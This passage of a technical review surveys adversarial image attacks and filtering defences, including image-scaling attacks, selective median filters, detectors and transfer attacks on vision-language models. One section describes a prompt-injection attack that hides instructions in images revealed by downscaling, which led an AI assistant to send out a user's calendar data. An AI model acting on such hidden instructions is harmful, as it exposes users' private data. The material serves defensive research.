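The best-known test of whole-image filtering is in *Feature Squeezing*, where Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) ran several simple filters on pictures altered by eleven attacks. The attackers had full access to the model but did not know the pictures would be filtered. For each attack, the researchers started with 100 pictures that the model labelled correctly and counted how many of the altered versions it labelled correctly after filtering. The networks were small by present standards, so the figures are best used to compare attacks.

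Of the attacks on ImageNet pictures, one of Carlini and Wagner's three alters only 0.3% to 0.5% of the pixels, or roughly 150 to 250, by up to nine tenths of the full range. The other attacks spread small changes widely. DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's other two attacks search for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and one of those two alters only a third to a half of the pixels. FGSM, the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, and BIM, which repeats it in small steps, try to increase the classifier's error as much as they can while keeping the change within a fixed limit.

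The table gives the percentage of attacked ImageNet pictures that the classifier labelled correctly. Ranges cover the attacks in each group and the various target labels. Bit-depth reduction, which rounds each colour to 16 levels, is a useful comparison, although it is not a filter with a window.

| Filter | Few pixels | Smallest spread-out change | Fixed limit (FGSM, BIM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0–11 | 0–1 |
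| Bit depth, 4 bits | 38–67 | 44–84 | 4–5 |
| Median, 2×2 | 85 | 72–84 | 22–28 |
| Median, 3×3 | 79–81 | 66–79 | 33–41 |
| Non-local means | 43–47 | 57–87 | 10–25 |

The median is clearly best on few-pixel attacks. Its lead is even wider on the small CIFAR-10 pictures, where the 2×2 median restored 85% to 88% after Carlini and Wagner's few-pixel attack. Non-local means restored only 11%, as expected, since it tends to leave isolated dots alone. Some of the median's failures on ImageNet come from the filter itself rather than from surviving dots. The 2×2 median lowered accuracy on unattacked pictures from 69.7% to 65.4%, so at least 6% of correctly labelled pictures would have lost their correct label without an attack.

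More surprisingly, the median filter also did well against some spread-out changes. An attack that stops as soon as the label flips leaves the image just across the boundary between two labels, so a modest disturbance can send it back. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), a short follow-up, says that these attacks are so effective partly because they change as little as possible, which also makes a simple filter so effective against them.

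FGSM and BIM resist the filters much better. Xu and colleagues suspect that this is because they make larger changes, which fits FGSM but not BIM. On ImageNet, BIM's largest change averaged 0.004 of the full range, against 0.006 to 0.010 for the Carlini–Wagner attack that also minimises the largest change. Yet the 2×2 median restored only 28% of the BIM pictures, compared with 75% to 81% of the Carlini–Wagner pictures. A likelier reason is that BIM continues past the decision boundary. The model gave BIM pictures their wrong labels with an average confidence of 99.7%, compared with 81% to 90% for the Carlini–Wagner pictures. A high recovery rate on a dense change may therefore depend more on how soon the attack stopped than on the filter.

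The software's 2×2 median takes the larger of the two middle values, which matters for reproducing these results. Two white pixels out of four are enough to turn the result white, while a dark result needs three dark pixels. The filter therefore enlarges a white nine-pixel block to twelve pixels and shrinks a black one to four. This bias towards white may explain why, on MNIST (white handwritten digits on black), the 2×2 median restored only 36% to 39% of pictures from the Carlini–Wagner few-pixel attack, while the 3×3 median restored 59% to 67%.

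Xu and colleagues used these filters to detect attacks and did not propose any of them as a defence on its own. Their detector compared the model's label probabilities for a picture with those for its filtered copies and raised an alarm when they differed too much. With the best combination of filters for each dataset, it caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, with false alarms on 4%, 5% and 8% of clean pictures.

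The same split appears within those totals. On ImageNet the detector caught 98% to 100% of the few-pixel attacks but only 43% of FGSM and 64% of BIM attacks. If the filter leaves an attack intact, the original and the filtered copy get the same wrong label, so there is no difference to detect. The total of 86% also depends a good deal on the choice of attacks, since six of the nine on ImageNet were versions of Carlini and Wagner's. In a small test on MNIST, an attacker who knew of the detector and could change pixels without limit evaded it up to 68% of the time.

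### Scratches

A scratch is a useful intermediate case because its pixels touch, as in a patch, but it is very thin. In *Adversarial Scratches*, Giulivi, Jere and colleagues (2022) drew up to three coloured curves, each one pixel wide and at most 133 pixels long, on ImageNet pictures. A search program adjusted the curves' position, shape and colour using only the scores the model returned. The attack fooled a ResNet-50 classifier on 97.9% of pictures and altered 332 pixels on average.

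The researchers then applied two defences to the 979 attacked pictures. The attack was not designed to survive either. A 3×3 median filter on each colour channel restored the right label for 77.1% of the pictures. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, restored it for 41.4% at its best setting. On 1,000 unattacked pictures, the median filter lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 73.0%, a loss of 3.7 percentage points, while the best JPEG setting lowered it by 2.3 points. Lighter JPEG compression, at quality 99, lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points but restored the right label for only 25.7% of the attacked pictures.

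The median's lead is unsurprising because it deletes thin lines, whereas JPEG has no rule for discarding outliers and only slightly alters the scratch. It is less clear why the median still failed on 22.9% of pictures. The filter itself must cause some of these failures, since the drop in accuracy on clean pictures means that about one correctly labelled picture in twenty loses its label even without an attack. The shape of the curves may explain others. If the software draws a diagonal as a staircase, in steps of one pixel across and one down, every window centred on the line contains five of its pixels, so the whole staircase survives. Two curves that cross or run side by side can also put five pixels in a window.

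A 3×3 median filter does not remove a scratch two pixels wide, because the scratch fills six of the nine pixels in the filter's window. Giulivi and colleagues chose scratches as something an attacker could draw on a real road sign with a marker or spray can. A camera close to the sign would record such a line as several pixels wide. They expect that simple filters may not work against extended versions of the attack.

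### One filter, six attacks

In *A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning*, Ahmed, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) at the Indian company Infosys compared filters across a wider range of attacks. They used 100 X-rays of bone fractures, a classifier with an accuracy of about 99%, and six ready-made attacks from a public software library. They aimed the attacks at the classifier without a filter, so none was designed to get past one. The table shows the percentage of attacked X-rays that the classifier labelled correctly after filtering. Total variation denoising reduces the overall difference between neighbouring pixels while keeping strong edges.

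| Attack | Median | Bilateral | Gaussian blur | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel (a few separate pixels) | 98 | 52 | 97 | 90 |
| Carlini–Wagner, smallest total change | 71 | 49 | 58 | 83 |
| SimBA (random wave patterns) | 34 | 6 | 17 | 36 |
| DeepFool | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| BIM | 1 | 19 | 1 | 17 |
| FGSM | 1 | 34 | 2 | 22 |
| Mean of the six | 35.7 | 28.0 | 30.3 | 42.7 |

The review describes the median filter's 35.7% as the share of all attacked pictures that it restored, but the figure is the plain average of the six rows and isn't typical of any of them. It would fall to 23% without the pixel attack, and would be near 98% if all the attacks were scattered-pixel attacks. A defender who expects one kind of attack should use the row for that attack instead of the average.

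The results are consistent with how the filters work. The bilateral filter preserves strong dots, and it restored barely half of the pixel-attack pictures, fewer than the median filter, but it did far better than the median on FGSM. Gaussian blur almost matched the median on the pixel attack, so the faint smudge that blurring leaves was evidently too weak to mislead the classifier on these pictures. One test on X-rays is weak evidence for preferring blur, though, since the attacker can always make more dots.

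The DeepFool row is an outlier and shouldn't carry much weight. DeepFool searches for a small change, and Xu and colleagues restored 72% of their DeepFool pictures on ImageNet with a 2×2 median filter, compared with 9% here. The review gives the average DeepFool change as 0.097 of the full range in one table and 0.0018 in another, so it is hard to tell how large a change the filter had to remove.

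Ahmed and colleagues also tried filters on an object detector, a model that finds and labels the cars, pedestrians and traffic lights in a street scene. The attacks were all dense, with average changes of 15 to 23 brightness steps per value. Filtering restored the original output in under 1% of cases. The test was severe, since changes that large are plainly visible as noise, but it gives no evidence that a small window can cope with a strong dense change.

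### Vision-language models

Since 2025 much of the testing has moved to vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in text. Attackers usually cannot see inside the commercial model, so they use freely available models to design a dense change to the picture. The change makes those models represent the picture much as they would a chosen target picture, and the attackers hope it will have the same effect on the commercial model.

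Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, include a 3×3 median filter in their tests. They attacked six commercial models from three companies, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, using 100 pairs of source and target pictures per model. They could change each pixel value by up to 16 steps out of 255. They asked each model to describe the altered picture and counted the attack as successful if another model judged the description close enough to that of the target.

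The paper's own attack succeeded 85.5% of the time without a filter and 60.5% with the median filter. Success rates for two earlier attacks fell further, from 69.0% to 38.2% and from 63.8% to 34.3%. None of the three attacks was designed to survive a median filter, so these results probably overstate the filter's protection. An attack counted as successful only if the model's description matched the attacker's target image. When an attack failed, the model may still have described the real image wrongly, but the test did not measure this.

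Even so, the median did better than the other simple methods. The strongest attack still succeeded 80.3% of the time after JPEG compression, 77.8% after rounding the colours to 16 levels and 73.7% after total variation denoising. With two neural networks designed to clean attacked images, the rates were 61.8% and 58.7%, about the same as with the median, which needs no training. This is the best recent evidence that a median filter helps against a dense change, but the benefit may be small, since more than half of the attacks still succeeded.

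*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that a Gaussian filter with σ = 0.5 cut the success rates of two attacks on GPT-5.4 to below 10%, and that it worked better than either JPEG compression or trimming the picture's edges. The blur is barely visible at that setting, because the centre pixel keeps about 62% of the weight. But GPT-5.4 was already hard to attack. In a larger test by Jia and colleagues, one of the two attacks, M-Attack-v2, succeeded on unfiltered images only 38% of the time against GPT-5.4, compared with 72% against Claude Opus 4.8. The low success rates with the filter are therefore partly due to GPT-5.4's own resistance, and the same blur may not protect another model as well.

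The choice of attack can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025), one of the cleaning networks that Jia and colleagues later tested kept an earlier attack's success rate on GPT-4o below 10%. The paper's new attack succeeded 61% of the time against the same network and model. It matched the target more closely, so it could lose more of its effect before failing, much as BIM could in 2017.

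*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) covers eight models and shows that the same defence can work much better on one model than on another. JPEG compression lowered the attack's average success rate from 43% to 29%. On GPT-4o it halved the rate, from 16.6% to 8.4%, but on OpenFlamingo, an open model that the attack fooled almost every time without a defence, the rate was still 74%. Rounding the colours made almost no difference on average, and on Gemini 2.0 the success rate rose slightly, from 12.4% to 13.3%. The most effective defence was DiffPure, which adds random noise to the picture and then uses an image generator to remove it. It lowered the average to 26% but needs far more computation than a filter.

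These four tests all use dense changes. The high recovery rates for scattered pixels were measured on classifiers, most of them from before 2025. A median filter works the same way whatever model follows it, so it should remove isolated dots just as well in front of a vision-language model. The model's answer may not recover as often, though, particularly for pictures of text, where a 3×3 median can delete the thin strokes of small letters along with the dots.

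## Filtering only the pixels that a resizing step reads

A whole-image filter recomputes every pixel because the defender does not know which ones an attacker has altered. In a scaling attack, however, the attacker has to alter pixels that the resizing step reads, and a defender who knows the resizing method can calculate which pixels those are. A filter can then repair those pixels from their neighbours and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

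### Why resizing can be exploited

Quiring and colleagues traced the weakness to the relation between two numbers. The scaling ratio β is the width of the original picture divided by the width of the resized one. The kernel width σ is the number of neighbouring source pixels, counted along one direction, that the resizing method combines into each new pixel. For a single row of source pixels s, the new pixel at position p is

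d(p) = Σ w(p·β − u) · s(u), summed over every position u

The kernel w is a set of weights that falls to zero outside a width of σ. Each step of one pixel in the small picture moves the kernel β pixels along the large one. If β is greater than σ, the kernel skips some pixels, and these have no effect on the result. When the ratio is the same in both directions, the share r of source pixels that count is

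r ≤ σ² / β²

Nearest-neighbour scaling copies one source pixel for each new one. When software uses it to reduce an 896-by-896 picture to 224 by 224, β is 4 and σ is 1, so r is 1/16. The software reads only 50,176 of the large picture's 802,816 pixels, one from each 4×4 block. An attacker who overwrites those pixels controls the entire small picture, while the other 94% of the large one stays unchanged.

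The tampering is fainter when the attacker starts from a larger picture. If the visible and hidden pictures differ by about 80 brightness steps at a typical pixel, an attacker working at a ratio of four overwrites one pixel in 16, which gives a PSNR of 22 dB. At a ratio of eight, the attacker overwrites one in 64 and the PSNR rises to 28 dB, above the 25 dB that counts as a strong match. Quiring and colleagues showed attack images to 36 people, who failed to notice most of those made for nearest-neighbour and similar narrow kernels when the ratio exceeded five.

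The underlying effect is aliasing. When samples are too far apart to record fine detail, the detail shows up as a false pattern, like the moiré stripes in photographs of woven cloth. The usual remedy is to smooth the picture while shrinking it, using a kernel at least as wide as the step between samples. But many programs use a small fixed width however much they shrink the picture. The table gives the kernel widths that Quiring and colleagues found in the 2020 source code of three common libraries.

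| Method | OpenCV | TensorFlow | Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | – | 6β |
| Area | β | β | β |

Pillow was exposed only through its nearest-neighbour method, because its other methods use kernels that widen with β and leave no gaps. In the other two libraries, kernels with fixed widths of 2, 4 and 8 can use fewer pixels than those widths suggest. Their weight is zero at every non-zero whole-number distance from the centre, so a kernel centred exactly on a pixel copies that pixel and ignores its neighbours. This happened at every whole-number ratio in TensorFlow and at every odd one in OpenCV. TensorFlow's bilinear method would therefore read one pixel in 16 in the example, the same as nearest-neighbour scaling. An attacker who chooses the size of the upload can choose such a ratio.

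The attack takes little skill. Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, copied each pixel of a small picture into the four places that TensorFlow's bilinear method reads, without any optimisation. He hid 299-by-299 pictures in 1,000 ImageNet pictures resized to 2000 by 2000. The classifier Inception V3 gave the hidden picture's label 86.6% of the time, close to its 86.9% accuracy on ordinary pictures.

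### Why the filter has to come first

Resizing discards the clean pixels that a filter needs and leaves an ordinary picture of a different subject. In the 896-pixel example, 15 of every 16 pixels are clean before resizing and none are afterwards.

A selective filter also has to clean the pixels that the resizing step reads, and these differ between libraries. For a reduction by four, TensorFlow's nearest-neighbour method, as Quiring and colleagues describe it, reads positions 0, 4, 8 and so on along each row, while Pillow's reads 2, 6, 10 and so on. A filter set up for TensorFlow but used with Pillow would repair pixels that Pillow does not read and leave the attacker's pixels in place. Tests on clean images would not reveal the mistake, because those images would still come through well.

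It is safer to get the positions from the resizing software itself. Lohn did this by lighting one pixel at a time in a 100-by-100 picture and recording its effect on one pixel of a 5-by-5 result. There is also a quicker way, because common libraries resize first horizontally and then vertically, which amounts to multiplying the picture S by two fixed matrices:

D = L · S · R

The software reads a row of S if the corresponding column of L contains a non-zero number, and a column of S if the corresponding row of R contains one.

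A system that feeds several models needs a separate list of pixels for each input size. Lohn made one picture that showed a sloth at full size, a shark at 299 by 299 and a boat at 224 by 224. Cleaning only the pixels for the shark would have left most of the boat. A hidden picture can also lower accuracy at a size it wasn't made for. When the classifier VGG16 received the 1,000 attack pictures at 224 by 224, its accuracy on the visible content fell from 71.3% to 34.3%, although it almost never gave the hidden picture's label.

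### The selective median filter

The filter that Quiring and colleagues propose replaces only the pixels that the resizing step reads. For each one, it takes a surrounding window of 2β by 2β pixels and leaves out the pixel itself and any others that the resizing step reads, since an attacker may have altered all of them. It then replaces the pixel with the median of the rest. Once it has replaced them all, the usual resizing method runs.

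In the 896-pixel example, the window is 8 by 8 pixels. The resizing step reads every fourth pixel in each direction, so it reads four of the window's 64 pixels. In a flat area, an attacker has to alter about 30 of the other 60 to control the median.

Neighbouring windows overlap by half, so each unread pixel belongs to four windows, and altering it can help the attacker control four medians. Controlling all 50,176 medians would still require altering about 30 × 50,176 / 4, or 376,000, pixels, which is 47% of the picture, compared with 6% without the filter. The overlap also makes the attack harder, because a pixel can hold only one value and the attacker may need different values for the four windows.

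With nearest-neighbour scaling, leaving out the other read pixels makes little difference, since four bad values in 64 can hardly move a median. It matters more with wider kernels. OpenCV's bilinear method reads a quarter of the pixels at this ratio, so the filter discards 16 of the 64 and uses the other 48. OpenCV's bicubic method reads all of them, so the filter has no pixels left to use. But most of the bicubic weight falls on the middle four pixels of each group of 16, and a practical filter could treat only those as read.

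The filter changes only one in 16 pixels of the large picture, but nearest-neighbour scaling keeps only those pixels, so every pixel that reaches the model is a median. An 8×8 window on the large picture covers the same area as a 2×2 window on the small one, so the filter should lose roughly as much detail as a very small median filter applied at the model's input size.

### Random picks and plain averages

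The median filter's running time grows with the square of the ratio. For a 224-by-224 result, it handles about 3 million values per colour channel at a ratio of four and about 20 million at a ratio of ten. Quiring and colleagues also propose a selective random filter, which uses the same windows and exclusions but copies one of the remaining pixels at random. Its running time does not depend on the ratio, but the copied pixels add noise, and the same upload can produce a different picture each time.

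Quiring and colleagues calculate that, for a scaling ratio of five and a 200 by 200 output, an attacker would have to guess among 4 million combinations. They add the choices for the 40,000 output pixels instead of multiplying them, so the real number is vastly larger. But the attacker doesn't need to guess the combination, because altering a fifth of each window puts an altered value into about a fifth of the output pixels, whichever pixel the filter picks from each window.

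Area scaling needs no separate filter, because it replaces the vulnerable resizing method. Each new pixel is the average of a β-by-β block, so every source pixel has the same weight. To raise the average of a 16-pixel block from 120 to 220, an attacker would have to turn 12 of its pixels white.

Averaging leaves traces of an attack designed for a weaker method, so area scaling did not always restore the original label. One white pixel in a grey block raises the average by about 8 brightness levels but would not change the selective median.

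Anti-aliasing, an option in some resizing functions, works similarly by widening the kernel as the ratio grows. When Lohn switched it on in TensorFlow, Inception V3 gave the hidden picture's label only 0.3% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, and labelled the visible picture correctly 82.1% of the time. Inception V3's accuracy on clean pictures fell from 86.9% to 85.0%, and VGG16's from 71.3% to 69.0%. Lohn warns that resizing large pictures this way can be orders of magnitude slower.

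### What the selective filters recovered

Quiring and colleagues made their attacks from 600 ImageNet source images, each paired with a random target image of a different class. The scaling ratios ran from 2 to 10, with 120 images in each of five bands. With no defence, the VGG19 classifier gave the attack images the target's label every time, except with Pillow's bilinear method, where it did so 87% of the time.

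The next test applied each filter to the attack images that had fooled the classifier and kept their original appearance. With either filter, none of these images produced the attacker's label. The table shows the percentage of pictures that received their original prediction after filtering, with ranges across the libraries. The clean pictures were a separate set of 600.

| Resizing method | Median, attacked | Median, clean | Random, attacked | Random, clean |
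|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 99.6–100 | 99.0–99.6 | 88.1–89.3 | 89.1–90.4 |
| Bilinear | 100 | 98.9–99.4 | 97.7 | 97.7–98.0 |
| Bicubic | 100 | 99.2–99.4 | 91.4–91.7 | 92.0–93.4 |

The random filter did about as badly on clean pictures as on attacked ones, so most of its errors must come from its own noise. Bilinear scaling probably reduces that noise the most because it averages several of the randomly picked pixels.

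The median filter's figures are excellent, but they may make it look slightly better than it is. Quiring and colleagues judged whether an attack had worked by looking for a match among the classifier's five most likely labels. If they judged recovery the same way, a picture could lose its first-choice label and still count as recovered. The choice of measure can matter, as Lohn's results show. On clean pictures, anti-aliasing lowered Inception V3's accuracy by 1.9 percentage points for the first choice but only 0.4 for the top five.

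Quiring and colleagues measured average running time over 2,000 images on a server processor. Both filters took much longer than nearest-neighbour scaling alone, but only a little over a tenth as long as one pass through VGG19. A graphics chip would speed up the model considerably, so a filter left on the main processor would take up a larger share of the total time.

Simpler filters can also stop a scaling attack that was not designed to withstand them. In *Adversarial RAW*, Li and Chen (2022) tampered with raw sensor data before the camera's software converted it into a colour image. Mean and median filters each cut the attack's success rate to zero. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier gave the target's label, so the success rate would not measure the smudges that a mean filter leaves.

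### How much of each window the attacker must change

Quiring and colleagues also attacked their own median filter. Their adaptive attacker knows the filter and wants a pixel that the resizing step reads to keep its planted value v after filtering. If the window's median is below v, the attacker raises the highest value still below v to v, and repeats this until the median reaches v. They prove that no attack can succeed with fewer changes if the windows do not overlap.

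The number of values the attacker must change depends on how many clean values already lie beyond v. In a window of 60 values, the attacker needs about 30 at or above v. If 12 clean values are already there, changing 18 others, or 30% of the window, is enough. The filter can therefore fail before the attacker controls half of each window.

In the experiments, the median filter stopped most attacks until the attacker could change about 40% of the pixels in each window. A few attacks succeeded at 20%, but by then the picture was a visible mixture of the source and the target, and people who looked at the attack images nearly always noticed. The random filter failed more gradually, and the attacker had to change more pixels to defeat it.

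Quiring and colleagues count an attack as failed if it is visible. This is reasonable only if somebody looks at the picture. If nobody does, the attacker can upload the target picture without disguising it. The defence matters when a person is supposed to see the same content that a model processes, as when a moderator reviews an upload or a user passes on a picture that someone else made.

Area scaling did well by the same standard. One attack changed every pixel in a block by a similar amount, and another set a few pixels to black or white. Both always produced the target's label, but they overwrote so much of the source that PSNR averaged only 8.6 dB and 6.7 dB respectively. When the attacker could pick the source picture most similar to the target, the averages rose to 16 dB and 12 dB, but the target was still plainly visible. Against Pillow's wide kernels, an attack restricted to less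 conspicuous changes failed on all 120 pictures with bilinear scaling and on all but one with bicubic.

All of these attackers were trying to hide a complete, unrelated picture. A smaller aim costs much less. If an attacker has to change k pixels in a window to move its median from m to v, the analysis by Quiring and colleagues gives this limit on the sum of the squared changes:

‖Δ‖₂² ≤ k · (m − v)²

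Changing half the pixels in a picture by 100 intensity levels gives a PSNR of 11 dB, which anyone would notice, while changing them by 2 levels gives 45 dB, which nobody would. The median filter is therefore good at stopping an attacker from injecting a different picture but poor at stopping a slightly altered version of the same picture, which is all that an attack on the model itself needs.

### Attacking the model through the filter

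In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) combined the two kinds of attack. They adapted two existing methods, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, which need only the label that a system returns. Both methods test random noise to find which way to change a picture so that a smaller alteration still produces a wrong label. Gao and colleagues generated the noise at the model's input size and translated it into changes to the large picture, so the search concentrates on changes that survive resizing.

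At first the median filter made the search stall. For example, if a window holds the values 1, 2 and 3 and the attacker keeps raising the middle one, the median rises to 3 and then stays there. Gao and colleagues solved this by planning each step with a weighted average of the window's middle values, which spreads the change over several pixels. The system under attack still used the real median.

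They tested the attack on 672-by-672 ImageNet pictures, which OpenCV's bilinear method reduced to 224 by 224 for a ResNet-50 classifier. Because the ratio is odd (three), the software should read only one pixel in nine. An attack succeeded if it produced any wrong label while keeping the total change below a limit equivalent to about two thirds of a brightness step per value. The table shows success rates in per cent. The column for the model alone gives results for the ordinary attack on a 224-by-224 picture, without resizing.

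| Attack | Queries per picture | Model alone | Resizing, no filter | Resizing with median filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 10,000 | 33.0 | 74.0 | 39.2 |
| HopSkipJump | 20,000 | 53.0 | 90.0 | 67.0 |
| Sign-OPT | 10,000 | 30.5 | 66.3 | 34.4 |
| Sign-OPT | 20,000 | 51.6 | 86.3 | 59.4 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that four of the five defences they tried, the median filter and three detection methods, fail to protect the resizing step. They count a defence as a failure if the attacker still does better with the resizing step than without it. The median filter fails by this standard in every row of their results, but it removes much of the attacker's advantage. At 20,000 queries, it removed 62% of what HopSkipJump gained from resizing and 78% of what Sign-OPT gained. Against an attack without the improved planning step, it held the success rate to about 34%, well below the rate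 for the model alone.

The fifth defence, the random filter, prevented the resizing step from giving the attacker any extra help. On average, its random choices give all the pixels in a window equal weight, which has the same effect as area scaling. Area scaling and Pillow's bilinear method also prevented this in separate tests, where the attacker had full access to the model. The model's own weakness remained, as it would with any defence against scaling attacks.

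The two papers reach different conclusions about the median filter because they assume different attackers. Quiring and colleagues assume one who hides a second picture, needs no knowledge of the model and wants a particular label. Gao and colleagues assume one who makes a faint change tailored to one model, sends it thousands of queries for each picture and accepts any wrong label. In the second case, the change that reaches the model is dense, and a median filter handles dense changes poorly wherever it runs.

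Thousands of queries can be cheap. Gao and colleagues tried the attack on Tencent's commercial image service, where 3,000 queries cost $1.18 per picture. With twice the earlier limit on the size of the change, exploiting the resizing step raised the success rate from 21.8% to 51.7%. Larger uploads raise it further. In a test on face photographs with the same looser limit, 20,000 queries and no filter, the success rate was 18.3% on the model alone, 86.2% with pictures of 672 by 672 pixels and 100% with pictures of 1120 by 1120.

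Gao and colleagues therefore advise defenders to use a robust resizing method rather than add a filter to a weak one. Area scaling is the better choice where the resizing method can be changed, since it held up in both sets of tests. The selective median filter is more useful where the method must stay the same, or where recovering the original label matters more than stopping an attacker who can query the model many times.

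### Hidden text in AI assistants

Newer models are less likely to require a fixed input size, but the software around them often still shrinks large uploads. The 2025 attack by Trail of Bits, which made Google's Gemini CLI send out a user's calendar data, also worked on Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the AI service Genspark. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size picture, so the hidden instructions never appeared on the screen.

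Trail of Bits hide text in a picture with large dark areas so that the text appears when a bicubic method shrinks the picture. They adjust the pixels that the method weights most, which turns the dark background red in the smaller picture. They leave the shapes of the letters mostly unchanged, so the letters stay black and stand out against the red.

A selective median filter should undo this at high ratios, because the altered pixels are surrounded by dark ones and the filter would make the background dark again. The effect of area scaling is harder to predict. It would leave the background faintly red, which might be enough to make black letters readable even if it were too weak to change a classifier's label. Trail of Bits tested neither defence, and its post mentions no fix by any of the companies concerned.

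They first recommend not shrinking images at all and limiting the dimensions of uploads instead. If a system has to transform an image, it should show the user the version that the model receives, even in command-line tools. They consider secure design of the whole system the strongest defence, and say that text in an image should never trigger a sensitive action, such as sending data, unless the user explicitly confirms it. This would also limit the harm from hidden text that no filter can remove.

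Trail of Bits advise against relying on the least vulnerable resizing method, because attacks are not limited to the three common methods. This conflicts with the advice of Gao and colleagues, but the two are easy to combine. Area scaling removes the uneven weights that this kind of attack depends on, and a preview and a confirmation step guard against attacks that still get through.

Later work leaves it largely unclear how well filters protect assistants. Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses to refine their attack images but tested no filter. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* tested filters on 100 images that were reduced from 512×512 to 64×64 pixels before reaching Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model. A 3×3 median filter and area resampling barely changed the attack's success rate, while a detector that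 compares the text readable at different sizes more than halved it in a separate test.

That result is weak evidence about the attack by Trail of Bits, because these pictures carry their text in broad shapes, which both filters preserve, rather than in the few pixels that a resizing step reads. Attacks with these pictures also depend on an extreme reduction in size. Their average success rate on four commercial models fell from 59% at 64 by 64 pixels to 18% at 128 by 128 and 7% at 224 by 224. When *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* placed the pictures on web pages, the two AI agents it tested took a harmful action in about 4% of cases, compared with about 2% for the comparison images.

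## Detecting an attack by comparing an image with its filtered copy

A selective median filter greatly changes an image that carries a scaling attack but only slightly changes a clean one. A defender can therefore filter a copy of an uploaded image and raise an alarm if the copy differs from the original by more than a threshold. Feature squeezing makes a similar comparison using the model's outputs, but the methods here compare the images themselves, so they need no model.

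Detection has uses that removal does not. Quiring and colleagues (2023) mention scanning an image collection for tampering, protecting a proprietary system whose resizing step nobody can change, and checking each image once where area scaling would be too slow.

### What the detectors measure

The **clean filter** method compares whole pictures. If A is the upload and V is the selective median filter, the filtered copy is A′ = V(A), and the score is the PSNR or the SSIM of the two. SSIM (structural similarity) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of matching areas:

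SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the two areas, σ₁² and σ₂² their variances, and σ₁₂ their covariance. The small constants c₁ and c₂ keep the division stable. Identical areas score 1, and a low score signals a possible attack.

The **patch-clean filter** is meant for local modification. It resizes A and A′ to the model's input size, which gives D and D′, and cuts both into overlapping tiles of 44 by 44 pixels. (The "patches" in its name are these tiles, not stickers.) It then computes the PSNR of each pair of tiles, vᵢ, and the score

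| mean(vᵢ) − min(vᵢ) |

If the attacker has altered one small area, a few tiles match badly and the minimum drops well below the mean.

The **targeted patch-clean filter** uses tiles of 22 by 22 pixels from the full-size picture and compares only the pixels that the resizing step reads. If Ψ selects those pixels, each tile gives a list of differences:

uᵢ = | Ψ(A′ᵢ) − Ψ(Aᵢ) |

The program reduces each list to its 0.6 quantile, q(uᵢ), the value that 60% of the differences do not exceed. The score is

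| max(q(uᵢ)) − mean(q(uᵢ)) |

Because the method uses a quantile, a tile stands out only if more than about 40% of its read pixels have changed a lot, so one sharp detail cannot trigger the alarm.

Quiring and colleagues compared these filters with two methods that look for the regular spacing of the altered pixels. A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, and its spectrum shows the strength of each wave. Changes at regular intervals produce peaks in the spectrum at positions that the defender can calculate. If software shrinks a picture to m′ rows and n′ columns, the peaks lie at

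(c₁ + k₁·m′, c₂ + k₂·n′)

where (c₁, c₂) is now the centre of the spectrum and k₁ and k₂ are whole numbers. The peak-spectrum method averages the strengths around these positions and ranks the result against the whole spectrum. The peak-distance method measures how far the strongest point in each part of the spectrum lies from the expected one.

### Whole pictures and small squares

The test used 585 attack pictures for each combination of resizing method and library, and 585 clean pictures. The detectors were tuned on half of each set, with thresholds that gave false alarms on 1% of clean pictures, and tested on the other half. Global attacks replaced the whole resized picture, and local attacks put a black square of 225 pixels in one corner.

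Accuracy is the share of all test pictures, attacked or clean, that the detector classified correctly. A detector that never raises an alarm scores 50%, because half the pictures are clean. The table also gives the share of attacks caught, which is calculated from the accuracy and the false-alarm rate. All figures are percentages, averaged over the resizing methods.

| Detector | Global, accuracy | Global, caught | Local, accuracy | Local, caught |
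|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean filter (median, SSIM) | 99.80 | 100 | 50.15 | 1 |
| Patch-clean filter | 49.95 | 0 | 75.72 | 53 |
| Targeted patch-clean filter | 96.54 | 94 | 76.38 | 54 |
| Peak spectrum | 99.90 | 100 | 89.81 | 81 |
| Peak distance | 100.00 | 100 | 80.98 | 63 |

The filter-based methods miss almost half of the local attacks. Their accuracy is still about 76% because they correctly pass nearly all the clean pictures. The paper mistakes this accuracy for the detection rate when it says that the methods detect at least three in four local attacks.

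Accuracy also varied widely between resizing methods. On local attacks, the targeted filter's accuracy was 86% with nearest-neighbour scaling but only 56% with OpenCV's bicubic method, where it caught about one attack in seven. Bicubic scaling uses a wider kernel that reads more pixels, so the attacker has to alter more of them. This leaves the filter with more to reconstruct and fewer clean pixels to work from. It also produces stronger peaks, which raised the peak-spectrum method's accuracy from 85% to 94%.

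Accuracy also depends on the trigger's appearance. Peak-spectrum accuracy was 93% for a black circle of 305 pixels and 79% for a rainbow-coloured square, whose mixed colours produce weaker peaks. The researchers got almost the same results whichever of the three triggers they used to tune the detector.

### Why the whole-image score misses a small square

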